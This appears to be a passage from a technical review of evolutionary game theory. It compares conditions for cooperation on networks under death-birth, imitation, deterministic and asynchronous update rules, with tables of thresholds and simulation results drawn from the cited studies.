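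Chen gives the corresponding formula for imitation, which can be written as ((k + 2)N − 2k − 2)/(N − 2k − 2). On a cycle, where k = 2, the two formulas reduce to the exact results that Ohtsuki and Nowak had already derived by following the borders of a single cluster:

- death-birth: b/c > 2 + 4/(N − 4)
- imitation: b/c > 4 + 18/(N − 6)

The table applies the formulas to some common networks.

| Network | Players | Neighbours | Death-birth | Imitation |
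|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 6 | 2 | 4.00 | None |
| Cycle | 100 | 2 | 2.04 | 4.19 |
| 4 × 4 torus | 16 | 8 | None | None |
| 6 × 6 torus | 36 | 4 | 4.86 | 7.92 |
| 10 × 10 torus | 100 | 4 | 4.26 | 6.56 |
| 10 × 10 torus | 100 | 8 | 9.33 | 11.98 |
| 100 × 100 torus | 10,000 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.01 |
| 100 × 100 torus | 10,000 | 8 | 8.01 | 10.02 |

A simulation on a 10 × 10 torus with eight neighbours should therefore find a threshold near 9.33. A modeller who expected 8 could mistake the difference for a new effect, but it comes entirely from the size of the population. To keep this correction below 1% under death-birth updating, a lattice with four neighbours needs a little over 600 players and one with eight neighbours needs about 1,400.

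A simulated threshold also contains random error, which is hard to reduce under weak selection. On the 10 × 10 torus with k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula for ρC gives 0.01085, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Separating the two by three standard errors takes more than 100,000 runs, and over a million at b = 4.5, which is closer to the threshold. Allen and colleagues used 500,000 runs for each of their simulated points.

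### Chen's proof and the role of triangles

Chen extended these formulas to a general rule for large networks. He treated death-birth and imitation updating as small disturbances of the voter model, in which individuals copy random neighbours, and calculated the first-order effect of each disturbance on the chance of a takeover. Under death-birth updating, for any fixed k and b/c, weak selection favours cooperation on every large enough k-regular network if b/c is above k and opposes it if b/c is below k. Under imitation updating, the threshold is k + 2.

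Chen's theorem covers graphs with triangles, which pair approximation excludes. A square lattice with eight neighbours per node contains many triangles, yet its threshold still approaches 8. A triangle lets a walk return to its start in three steps, which affects p₃ and therefore, by the recurrence for tₙ, t₄, but the threshold depends only on t₁, t₂ and t₃. Pair approximation gets larger patterns wrong on this lattice but still gives the right threshold, because the threshold for the donation game under death-birth updating does not depend on those patterns.

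In a public goods game, each player contributes to groups made up of a player and all its neighbours. Wang and colleagues point out that the exact threshold for this game includes the clustering coefficient, which measures how common triangles are, while the threshold from pair approximation does not. Even where b/c > k holds on a lattice, pair approximation may therefore not work for a different game on the same lattice.

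The error in Chen's first-order formula depends on the network, so the proof does not give a single value of δ that is small enough for all large populations. Durrett draws a related distinction between "weak" selection, which usually means that payoff effects are of order 1/N, and "small" selection, where the effects are small but the population is infinite. The b/c > k rule also holds on infinite lattices with three or more dimensions. For these lattices, Durrett's results for small selection likewise give no threshold for birth-death updating, and Chen reports that the k + 2 rule for imitation has also been proved.

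### Irregular networks

When players have different numbers of neighbours, no formula in N and k is available, but a computer can still solve the coalescence equations. Allen and colleagues did this for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, generated with ten different models. Under death-birth updating, 71% of the networks had a positive threshold, so selection favours cooperation on them if the benefit is high enough. Most of the others had a negative threshold, so selection never favours cooperation on them but can favour spite, in which players lower their own payoff to harm others.

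The 71% figure would change if the collection had a different mix of models or densities. Within the collection, cooperation generally became harder as the average number of neighbours rose, and each positive threshold was above the network's own average. But networks with the same average had widely varying thresholds. Even knowing how many neighbours each player has is not enough to determine the threshold, because some of the 112 connected networks of six players match in this respect but have different thresholds. Of those 112 networks, 43 have a positive threshold. Of the six connected networks of four players, only the path, a line with open ends, has one.

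The arrangement of links affects the threshold, as well as their number. In a star, one hub is linked to many leaves, which have no links to each other. Every random walk alternates between hub and leaf, so a three-step walk ends at the same type of node as a one-step walk. Therefore t₃ equals t₁, and cooperation has no finite threshold. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2. Linking all the hubs of many large stars to one another lowers it to 3/2, although players have two neighbours on average. The threshold can therefore be lower than the average number of neighbours, although this did not happen in any network in the random survey.

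Strong ties between pairs of players also lower the threshold. In a large population where each player has four neighbours and divides its interactions equally among them, the threshold is 4. If one of the four ties is mutual and ten times as strong as the others, Allen and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of (10 + 3)²/(10² + 3) = 1.64. A player's chosen partner is then likely to choose that player too, so the benefits of cooperation tend to return to the cooperator.

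*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* identifies a large class of irregular networks on which the simple rule still holds. A network is isothermal if every player's tie strengths add up to the same total, as they would if all players spent the same amount of time interacting. The threshold is then (N − 2)/(N/κ − 2), where κ is the effective degree, an average of the players' effective numbers of neighbours that gives more weight to players with fewer. In one example with 30 players, the average number of neighbours is 5.6 but κ is about 2.47. Under birth-death updating, the condition on every isothermal network is the one derived above, −b − (N − 1)c > 0.

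For real networks, the exact thresholds are sometimes close to the average number of neighbours. Allen and colleagues calculate a threshold of 7.96 for a social network of 5,253 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US health study, where people have 6.5 neighbours on average. For a Facebook network of 4,039 people with 43.7 neighbours on average, the threshold is 48.5. These thresholds apply when payoffs are averaged; accumulated payoffs require a different formula.

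Exact calculation takes more computation as networks grow, because the number of equations rises with the square of the population. The Framingham calculation took about three and a half hours on a computing cluster. Wang and colleagues note that the largest population solved in the literature has around 5,000 players, whereas an ordinary laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000.

### Rules between the standard ones

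Two studies replace the apparently sudden break between a threshold of k and no threshold at all with a continuous scale.

Zukewich and colleagues let each update follow the death-birth order with probability p and the birth-death order otherwise. In a large population, the payoff comparisons derived above combine in the same proportions:

p(b − kc) + (1 − p)(−kc) > 0

This gives b/c > k/p. With four neighbours, the threshold is 4 under pure death-birth updating, 4.4 if a tenth of the updates are birth-death, and 8 if half of them are. Zukewich and colleagues conclude that only pure birth-death updating gives a qualitatively different outcome, so a result that relies on it may not hold if the rule changes slightly. Their simulations on a small square lattice, which contains many loops, agree well with the pair-approximation predictions.

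In a finite population, however, combining the exact conditions in the same way shows that the threshold disappears before p reaches zero, at p = k/(N − k). On a 10 × 10 torus with four neighbours, at least about 4% of updates must follow the death-birth order for any benefit to be large enough. Even when a threshold exists, it may be too high to matter in practice. At p = 0.1 in a very large population, the benefit would have to be 40 times the cost.

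In Wang and Szolnoki's (2023) *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, the revising player gives weight w to its own fitness and weight 1 − w to the average fitness of its neighbours, then keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour accordingly. Setting w = 0 gives death-birth updating. Setting w = 1/(k + 1) gives imitation updating, in which the player's own fitness counts as much as each neighbour's.

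Under weak selection, a cooperator must now earn more than a weighted average of its rivals. Direct neighbours have a weight of 2w/(1 + w) in that average, and players two steps away have the remaining (1 − w)/(1 + w). On a torus or another network where all positions are equivalent, the threshold is

(b/c)* = k(N − 2 + Nw)/(N − 2k − Nw)

which approaches k(1 + w)/(1 − w) in a large population. For k = 4, the large-population values are:

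| Weight on own fitness (w) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 (death-birth) | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 4.42 |
| 0.10 | 4.89 |
| 0.20 (imitation) | 6.00 |
| 0.50 | 12.00 |

A weight of only 0.1 raises the threshold by more than a fifth. It shifts competition from players two steps apart to direct neighbours, and between direct neighbours the benefit of cooperation gives no advantage. This effect is easy to overlook when building a model, because the weight applies equally to cooperators and defectors and seems only to make them slower to change.

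In a finite population, cooperation has no threshold when w exceeds 1 − 2k/N. Wang and Szolnoki tested this on square lattices, starting each run with about half the players cooperating. They counted cooperation as successful if the final share of cooperators, averaged over many runs, exceeded one half. On a 6 × 6 lattice, the limit on w is 7/9. The predicted b/c thresholds are 4.86 for w = 0, 14.2 for w = 0.4 and 34.8 for w = 0.6, and the average share of cooperators passed one half at values consistent with these. At w = 0.8, above the limit, raising b/c reduced the share of cooperators, as predicted. On a 20 × 20 lattice, where the limit is 0.98, cooperation had a threshold at all four values of w.

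Simulations with intermediate or strong selection have generally found the opposite, that reluctance to change strategy helps cooperators. Wang and Szolnoki attribute the difference to speed: defectors can invade quickly, while cooperators must first build a protective cluster, so slowing both down harms defectors more.

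## Thresholds under deterministic imitation

Under weak selection, a threshold is an average over the many arrangements that random copying produces. Deterministic imitation involves no averaging, because a border between cooperators and defectors moves if one particular payoff is higher than another, no matter by how much. Nowak (2006) points out in *Spatial Games* that on a lattice with eight neighbours per player (the squares a chess king can reach), a player's next strategy depends on only 25 cells: the player, its neighbours and their neighbours. Comparing a few payoffs within this 5 × 5 square is often enough to derive a threshold exactly.

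The game in this section is the weak prisoner's dilemma with accumulated payoffs, and all players update at once.

### A block of nine cooperators

Take a 3 × 3 block of cooperators on a lattice of defectors, and assume that players do not play against themselves. The payoffs in and around the block are:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |
| 2T | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2T |
| 3T | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3T |
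| 2T | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2T |
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |

The highest-earning defectors face the middle of a side, where they touch three cooperators and earn 3T. Their highest-earning cooperating neighbor earns 5, so they switch to cooperation if 5 > 3T, or T < 5/3. The defectors on either side of them have the same top payoffs among their neighbors, 5 for cooperators and 3T for defectors, so they switch under the same condition. A defector at an outer corner has one cooperating neighbor, which earns 3, and defecting neighbors that earn 2T, so it switches only if T < 3/2. The block therefore grows into a full 5 × 5 square when T is below 3/2. When T is between 3/2 and 5/3, it grows into a 5 × 5 square without corners, and Nowak reports that this shape keeps growing.

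The block can survive at values of T too high for it to grow. All eight outer cooperators are next to the middle one, which earns 8, so they keep cooperating unless 3T exceeds 8. For T between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks. Above 8/3, the outer eight switch to defection, and the middle one switches a step later.

In a 2 × 2 block, by contrast, every cooperator borders defectors. Each cooperator earns 3 and the highest-earning defectors earn 2T, so the block grows if T is below 3/2 and disappears in one step if T is above 3/2.

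A long straight front has the same two thresholds as the 3 × 3 block, because cooperators at the front earn 5 and those behind them earn 8. For general payoffs, Nowak and Sigmund (1999) give the condition for the front to advance in *Games on Grids*:

5R + 3S > 3T + 5P

Dividing by 3 gives the condition σR + S > T + σP from the section on criteria, with σ = 5/3. The conversion between games therefore works here, and in the donation game the front advances if b/c > 4. The weak-selection threshold for eight neighbours and death-birth updating is b/c = 8, but it applies to a takeover of the whole population, while the threshold of 4 applies only to the next move of a prepared front.

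A defector at the corner of a large square of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5T. The cooperators next to it can see other cooperators earning 8, so they switch to defection only if 5T > 8, or T > 8/5. Between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors advance at corners while cooperators advance along straight lines. Nowak's simulations in this range keep changing however long they run, and from most starting patterns the share of cooperators stays close to 0.30. Cooperators dominate below 8/5, and defectors dominate above 5/3.

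The donation game has no such range, because defectors gain at corners if 5b > 8(b − c), which means b/c < 8/3, and straight fronts of cooperators advance only if b/c > 4. Between 8/3 and 4, defectors don't gain at corners and straight fronts of cooperators don't advance. The conversion fails for the corner condition because it leaves out S and gives R and P different weights.

### Why cooperation changes in steps

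A cooperator's payoff is n, the number of its cooperating neighbours, and a defector's payoff is mT, where m is the number of its cooperating neighbours. The update rule depends only on the order of these payoffs. As T rises, that order can change only where n = mT, so every threshold is a fraction n/m. Changing T between two consecutive fractions does not alter the sequence of patterns that follows from a given starting pattern, as Burovski, Malyutin and Shchur (2018) note in *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices*.

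With eight neighbours there are ten such fractions between 1 and 2:

8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3, 7/4

With four neighbours there are only two thresholds, 4/3 and 3/2. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) analyse the four-neighbour case for general payoffs in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*. They use local comparisons like those above to divide the possible payoffs into five regimes, which range from large domains of cooperators to a complete takeover by defectors.

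On any finite network the list of fractions is finite, because neither n nor m can exceed the largest number of neighbours. That number is also the highest possible threshold, since once T exceeds it, a defector with a single cooperating neighbour earns more than any cooperator can.

Simulating more values of T within one interval therefore adds no information. Round values are also risky because at T = 1.2, 1.25, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 or 1.75, some cooperators and defectors have exactly equal payoffs, and the result can depend on how the program breaks ties.

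### Self-interaction and the 1992 coexistence range

In Nowak and May's 1992 model, each player on the lattice plays against its eight neighbours and itself. They found that cooperators and defectors coexist in a chaotically shifting pattern when T is between 1.8 and 2. According to Nowak and Sigmund, cooperators in this range average about 32% of the population, whatever the starting pattern.

A game against oneself adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's. This moves all the thresholds derived so far:

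| Event as T rises | Comparison without self-interaction | Threshold | Threshold with self-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone defector starts to spread | 8T > 8 | 1 | 9/8 |
| A 2 × 2 block of cooperators dies | 2T > 3 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Defectors gain at corners | 5T > 8 | 8/5 | 9/5 |
| Straight fronts of cooperators stop | 3T > 5 | 5/3 | 2 |
| A 3 × 3 block of cooperators dies | 3T > 8 | 8/3 | 3 |

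Both strategies grow in the range 9/5 to 2 with self-interaction and 8/5 to 5/3 without it, so self-interaction shifts the range upward and makes it three times as wide. Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, observe the same upward shift in their simulations.

Nowak and Sigmund write that the main results do not depend on whether players interact with themselves. Cooperators and defectors can coexist in either case, but self-interaction changes the values of T at which they do. At T = 1.70, cooperators dominate the lattice if players also play against themselves and nearly disappear from a random start if they do not. The two versions are easy to mix up. Nowak's list of possible thresholds for the model without self-interaction includes 9/5, which requires a cooperator with a payoff of 9, possible only with self-interaction.

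Self-interaction also lets cooperation spread from smaller clusters. Within the 1992 coexistence range, a 2 × 2 block of cooperators can grow. In the corresponding range without self-interaction, such a block dies at once, and only larger, rarer clusters can spread.

### The collapse near 5/3

*Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) examines how often such clusters form. It compares a 100 × 100 torus with a random regular graph, whose links follow no spatial order. Both networks have 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. Every run started from a random mix with about half the players cooperating and lasted 100 steps, with 1,000 runs for each of 24 values of T. Segovia-Martin presents the work as a direct extension of the 1992 study, but its players do not play against themselves.

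On the lattice, the final share of cooperators was 0.43 at T = 1.60, 0.21 at 1.65 and about 0.0002 at 1.67. On the random graph, the share declined at much lower values of T and was already 0.19 at T = 1.45.

These figures suggest a steep but continuous fall. Grouping them by interval, and leaving out values of T that produce ties, gives a staircase instead:

| T between | Lattice | Random regular graph |
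|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8/7 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 8/7 and 7/6 | 0.882 | 0.635 |
| 5/4 and 4/3 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 4/3 and 7/5 | 0.873 | 0.207 |
| 7/5 and 3/2 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 3/2 and 8/5 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 8/5 and 5/3 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 5/3 and 7/4 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 7/4 and 2 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

Where the study tested several values of T within one interval, the results agree to the last printed digit. The 0.43 at T = 1.60 matches neither neighbouring step because 5T exactly equals 8 there. Higher temptation can also come with slightly more cooperation. On the lattice, the share of cooperators is slightly higher for T between 5/4 and 4/3 than for T between 8/7 and 7/6.

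Segovia-Martin argues that the collapse on the lattice is "kinetic rather than critical". Rectangular blocks of at least 3 × 3 can grow at any T below 5/3, but from about T = 1.60, smaller and more irregular clusters stop growing or break up. On this account, cooperation collapses because too few clusters can still spread to fill the lattice in the time available. Segovia-Martin adds that growth slows as T approaches 5/3, with a speed of 5 − 3T.

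The last point conflicts with the study's data. The results at T = 1.65 and T = 1.66 are identical, although 5 − 3T falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Under this rule, a straight front either advances one cell per step or does not advance.

At the 5/3 step of the staircase, only one payoff comparison changes. A defector with three cooperating neighbours now earns more than a cooperator with five. Blocks and straight fronts of cooperators can grow only while the cooperator earns more. The fall from 0.21 to 0.0002 therefore results directly from large blocks losing their ability to grow, not from the loss of smaller clusters.

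At T = 8/5, only the comparison between 5T and 8 changes, which allows defectors to gain at corners. Here Segovia-Martin's explanation is partly right. The mean share of cooperators is 0.209, with a standard deviation of 0.140 across runs, which is very large for a population of 10,000. If each run ended either with no cooperators or at one common share, the mean and standard deviation imply that about 69% of runs ended at a share of 0.30 and 31% at zero. The number of clusters per run, which averages 65 with a standard deviation of 43, also gives about 69%. Nowak found the same share of 0.30 in long simulations.

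If this reading is correct, the fall from 0.88 to 0.21 has two causes. In most runs cooperators spread, but defectors' gains at corners kept the cooperators' share to about 30%. In roughly three runs out of ten, no cluster capable of growth survived the first few steps. This shortage of clusters depends on lattice size. If clusters form independently in different places, only about 1% of runs on a 200 × 200 lattice (0.31⁴) would have no surviving cluster, and the average share of cooperators would be close to 0.30.

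### Short runs and random starts

On the lattice, 100 steps give a surviving cluster time to spread, because a front that advances one cell per step in each direction can cross a 100 × 100 torus in about 50 steps. Above 5/3, every cluster left at the end was identical to one a step earlier, which suggests that these runs had settled. On the random graph at T = 1.45, an average of 181 clusters per run were still changing after 100 steps, so the share of 0.19 might be different in longer runs.

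The random starting mix has a larger effect. When half the players cooperate, a typical defector is next to four cooperators and earns 4T, more than the 3T it could earn next to an isolated block. Most blocks break up before the cooperators around them disappear. Very few blocks are isolated at the start. A given 3 × 3 square contains only cooperators and is surrounded by 16 defectors with probability 1 in 2²⁵, so such a block appears somewhere on the lattice about once in 3,400 runs. Segovia-Martin found 0.226 surviving clusters per run at T = 1.70, so nearly all of them must have formed during the first steps.

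Above T = 5/3, the argument about cluster formation works well. The number of surviving clusters fell from 0.226 per run at T = 1.70 to 0.050 at T = 1.80, although an isolated 3 × 3 block is equally stable at both values. The only comparison whose outcome changes between these values is 4T against 7. It does not occur in or around an isolated block, so it can only affect whether such blocks form.

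Cooperation does not collapse at T = 1.70 if cooperators start in 50 adjacent columns of the torus and defectors start in the other 50. Both fronts between them stay still, so the cooperator share remains at one half. The random starting mix at the same T ends with a cooperator share of 0.0002. Above T = 5/3, the final share depends more on the starting pattern than on T.

On the random graph, the typical survivor is a star: one cooperator and its eight cooperating neighbours. The hub earns 8, and an outer member with no other cooperating neighbour earns 1. The outer members keep cooperating because they imitate the hub, and in isolation the star survives until T reaches 8. It cannot grow, because the surrounding defectors are linked to its outer members but not to its hub. Stars are rare, but when T is above 5/3 they leave more cooperators on the random graph than blocks leave on the lattice,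 which reverses the ranking of the two networks. All 1,000 runs used the same random graph, so the exact numbers may be specific to it.

### Cycles and very long transients

A population of N players has 2^N possible patterns of cooperators and defectors. Under a deterministic rule, each pattern has exactly one successor, so the population must eventually repeat a pattern, and from then on it cycles or stays fixed. Wu and colleagues prove this for every finite network, except at values of T that produce ties.

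Short cycles appear in the simplest cases. On the eight-neighbour lattice without self-interaction, a lone defector among cooperators turns into a block of nine as soon as T exceeds 1. What happens next depends on T:

| T between | The block of nine defectors |
|---|---|
| 1 and 6/5 | shrinks back to one, then repeats (period 2) |
| 6/5 and 7/5 | shrinks to a cross of five, then to one, then repeats (period 3) |
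| 7/5 and 8/5 | stays as it is |
| above 8/5 | grows |

Small differences in the starting pattern can determine whether the population cycles or reaches full cooperation. When T is 1.65, a band of defectors 50 columns wide around the torus loses one column on each side at every step and disappears after 25 steps. A band 51 columns wide shrinks to one column in that time. Each defector in that column has six cooperating neighbors and earns 9.9, more than any cooperator, so the band widens to three columns. The defectors in the two outer columns then earn only 4.95, against 5 for the cooperators next to them, so the band shrinks back to one column and the cycle repeats forever.

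Some populations take a very long time to reach their cycle. Wu and colleagues repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments, with self-interaction and T between 1.8 and 2, starting from a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. Nowak and May had estimated from the growing pattern that the share of cooperators would eventually be 0.318. Wu and colleagues found that the population entered a cycle of four patterns after 1,016,833,950 generations, with 96 cooperators left among 9,801 players, a share of about 0.01. From random starts, 20 × 20 lattices reached a cycle within hundreds or thousands of generations, but 30 × 30 lattices typically took millions.

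Both figures are correct, but the share of about 0.3 is more useful for a large lattice, where it lasts longer than any practical simulation. On a small lattice, a long enough run can end far below 0.3. A paper that reports a "long-run share" in this range therefore needs to give its lattice size and run length.

Epperlein and Švígler (2018) prove in *On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs* that cycles can also have any length. For any social dilemma in which no two payoffs are equal, and any whole number p, some network and starting pattern produce a cycle of exactly p steps. The proof assumes averaged payoffs and synchronous updating.

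For the prisoner's dilemma, their network contains a chain of tightly knit groups. Cooperation starts in the first group, which always cooperates, and spreads to one more group at each step. A single defector is linked to every later group, so its payoff rises each time another group starts cooperating. Once the last group cooperates, this defector earns more than any cooperator, so all the groups linked to it switch back to defection at once and the process starts again. The number of cooperators increases at every step but one, so a short simulation could easily record a success for cooperation, whatever the payoffs.

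## Chance in copying and in the timing of updates

Both whom a player copies and when the player updates can be random. The death-birth model has both kinds of randomness and Nowak and May's lattice model has neither, so comparing the two cannot show which kind affects cooperation.

Other models contain only one of these two sources of chance. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, kept Nowak and May's copying rule but let players revise one at a time, in random order. In many of their simulations, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, had all players revise at the same time using the replicator rule. Under this rule, a player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

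| | All players revise at once | One player revises at a time, in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Players copy the best-paid neighbour | Nowak and May (1992) | Huberman and Glance |
| Chance affects whom they copy | Roca and colleagues, replicator rule | Ohtsuki and colleagues (2006), death-birth updating |

### The dispute over synchronous updating

Huberman and Glance objected that social systems seldom have a global clock that makes everybody revise at the same moment. They repeated the experiment from the previous section in which Nowak and May placed a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice. They do not state T, but their synchronous run reproduces one of the patterns published for that experiment. After 217 generations of that run, the lattice still contained both strategies in an intricate symmetric pattern. With asynchronous updating, everybody was defecting within about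 a hundred generations, and the same happened from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

Payoff comparisons like those in the previous section suggest why. On a long straight front with T = 1.85, each cooperator earns 6, including 1 from playing against itself, and each defector facing the cooperators earns 3T = 5.55. Each of these defectors would therefore switch to cooperation. If they all switch at once, the front moves forward one row and stays straight.

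If one of these defectors switches first, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 4T = 7.4. No cooperator next to them earns more than 7, so they keep defecting, and the new cooperator switches back when its turn comes. Cooperators can advance one at a time only if T < 7/4, but defectors still gain at corners when T is above 9/5. When T is between 9/5 and 2, both strategies can therefore spread under simultaneous revision, while one-at-a-time revision stops cooperators from advancing along straight fronts but doesn't stop defectors from gaining at corners.

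Huberman and Glance also tested asynchronous players who react to out-of-date payoffs. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations that covered T from 1 to 2 under both kinds of timing. They also varied the amount of chance in copying. In their rule, a player cooperates next with probability

(sum of cooperators' payoffs, each raised to the power m) / (sum of all payoffs, each raised to the power m)

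where both sums run over the player's neighbourhood. If one competitor earns 6 and another 5, the odds in favour of the first are 6 to 5 when m = 1, about 6 to 1 when m = 10 and more than 80 million to 1 when m = 100. An infinite m gives deterministic imitation. The reply used 80 × 80 lattices and m values of 1, 10, 100 and infinity, according to Grilo and Correia (2007), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

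Nowak and Sigmund agree with Huberman and Glance that coexistence requires synchronous updating when copying is deterministic and T is large, but report that cooperators persisted under both synchronous and asynchronous updating in substantial parts of the range tested. At m = 1, cooperators persisted over a wider range of T under asynchronous updating, although the range was small in both cases.

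Mukherji and colleagues then tested partial synchrony and mistakes in 1996. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, report their finding that cooperation already disappears if about 15% of players are out of step with the rest. Izquierdo and colleagues' own simulations use an 81 × 81 lattice with T = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start. They changed one assumption at a time:

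| Change to the 1992 model | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| Players choose a strategy at random in 4% of revisions | about 15% |
| Players choose a strategy at random in 5% of revisions | about 3% |
| Players revise one at a time | 0 |
| Players do not play against themselves | 0, apart from a few surviving initial clusters |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | 0, apart from a few surviving initial clusters |

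In the 5% case, random choices alone account for 2.5 of the 3 percentage points. At T = 1.3, by contrast, more than half of the players cooperated in the long run, even with all four kinds of change in place and only 25% cooperators at the start. Izquierdo and colleagues cite Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May's *Robustness of cooperation* (1996) and the 1994 work for the general point that cooperation is much more robust at lower T.

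The exchange settled that cooperators and defectors coexisting between T = 1.8 and 2 depends on all players updating at the same time. It did not support Huberman and Glance's broader doubt that lattices can sustain cooperation, because their evidence covered only one narrow range of T and one copying rule.

### When asynchronous updating helps

Grilo and Correia measured the effect of timing over a much wider range. In their simulations, each player revises with probability α at each time step. All players revise together when α = 1, and the process approaches one revision at a time as α becomes very small.

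The 2007 study used the 1994 copying rule on an 80 × 80 torus with eight neighbours and no self-interaction. When m was infinite or very large, lowering α tended to reduce cooperation. As m fell, lower values of α increasingly favoured cooperators. Comparing only the two extremes of timing can also miss effects at intermediate values. At m = 8 and T = 1.35, the cooperators' share was 0.231 lower at α = 0.5 than under synchronous updating (α = 1), but at α = 0.1 it was within 0.022 of the synchronous value.

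Grilo and Correia's *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2008) followed with a larger survey. It combined eight networks, ten values of α, eleven values of T from 1 to 2 and eight values of m, with 2,500 players and 30 runs per combination, for a total of more than 200,000 runs. In the large majority of combinations, cooperation increased as α fell. The exceptions had large m, which meant that players rarely copied anyone but their most successful neighbour. This majority is a share of the combinations tested, and six of the eight values of m were 10 or less.

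In the same study, Grilo and Correia tested whether the effect of asynchronous timing depends on its being random. In one version, timing was periodic: each player revised at fixed intervals of 2, 5 or 10 steps, starting at a randomly assigned step. The published averages imply that, where timing made any difference on small-world networks (lattices with some links rewired at random), moving from synchronous to random timing changed the cooperators' share by about 0.15, and moving to periodic timing changed it by about 0.14. These are averages of absolute changes, so they would not reveal cases in which the two kinds of timing had opposite effects, but Grilo and Correia found the same similarity when they separated the results by network, T and m. The effect seems to depend on whether players revise simultaneously rather than on whether the schedule is random.

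Grilo and Correia's *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?* traces the effect to whether the copying rule lets players adopt a less successful strategy. Under the replicator rule, cooperation stayed almost constant as α changed. When Grilo and Correia altered the rule so that players sometimes copied a neighbour who had earned less, the outcome became sensitive to timing. They also changed the 1994 rule so that players could not switch to the strategy with the lower total in the formula above. This removed most of the sensitivity at low m, but a weaker sensitivity remained at high m, where players nearly always copy the best-paid neighbour.

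One possible reason is that when players revise simultaneously, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector can copy each other and so swap strategies, which breaks up clusters. Such swaps cannot happen when players revise one at a time. The replicator rule prevents them even when players revise simultaneously, because only the player with the lower payoff ever copies the other.

### Copying rules across all two-by-two games

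Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez also varied the game. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. They varied S, the payoff for cooperating against a defector, from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, both in steps of 0.05, which gave 1,681 games. For each combination of copying rule and network, they ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players, usually for 10,000 generations.

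The grid includes three social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, S is negative and T is above 1. In the snowdrift game, S is positive and T is above 1, so a player does better by doing the opposite of their partner. In the stag hunt, S is negative and T is below 1, so a player does better by doing the same as their partner.

The table shows the average share of cooperators for each kind of game on a lattice with eight neighbours. The lattice figures come from *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), and the well-mixed values follow from the replicator equation with half the population cooperating at the start.

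| Game | Well mixed | Lattice, copying the best-paid neighbour | Lattice, replicator rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0.204 | 0.038 |
| Snowdrift game | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.406 |
| Stag hunt | 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.832 |

The lattice promotes cooperation in the stag hunt under both rules. In the snowdrift game, it promotes cooperation under one rule and reduces it under the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the benefit disappears once chance affects whom players copy. Roca and colleagues conclude that the benefit in this game is not robust and that, of the rules they surveyed, it is significant only under deterministic imitation.

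These averages give every pair of S and T equal weight. Dividing the donation game's payoffs by b − c places it on the same grid. In a large population, death-birth updating favours cooperation when b/c is 8 or more, which corresponds to T no higher than 8/7 and S no lower than −1/7. These games lie on a short line in one corner of the prisoner's dilemma region, so the average could be close to zero even if cooperation succeeded in all of them.

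The effect of the lattice also depends on triangles. A lattice with four neighbours per player has none, and it gave similar results to a random network with the same number of neighbours. With six or eight neighbours, lattices produced much larger effects than random networks. In these lattices, a player who has just joined a cluster is likely to be linked to several of its members.

The timing of updates made little difference in this survey. Synchronous and asynchronous updating gave very similar results under the replicator rule, but some differences appeared under the rule that lets players copy poorer neighbours, as Grilo and Correia's explanation would predict. Under deterministic imitation, the main differences were in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region. The weak prisoner's dilemma, where S is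 0, lies on the region's edge.

Roca and colleagues present their results as a correction of Hauert, whose 2002 survey used 51 × 51 lattices and measured cooperation after only 24 generations. They found that lattices of this size need well over 1,000 generations to settle under random copying. This is a serious objection to Hauert's numbers, but the two surveys' findings differ less than it suggests. Hauert's claim that the results hardly depend on the "update rule of the lattice" refers to the timing of updates, and Roca and colleagues mostly agree with it. Hauert had also already reported that more chance in copying brings results closer to those of a well-mixed population, and that cooperators can hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma when players copy in proportion to payoffs.

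### Why 5/3 and 9/7 are not directly comparable

For eight neighbours and the weak prisoner's dilemma, the earlier sections gave a threshold of T = 5/3 (≈ 1.67) under deterministic imitation and T = 9/7 (≈ 1.29) under death-birth updating with weak selection. This difference does not show that chance in copying lowers the threshold, because the two thresholds are for different outcomes. The first is for the growth of a straight front or a 3 × 3 block of cooperators, and the second is for a lone cooperator being more likely than a lone defector to take over a large population.

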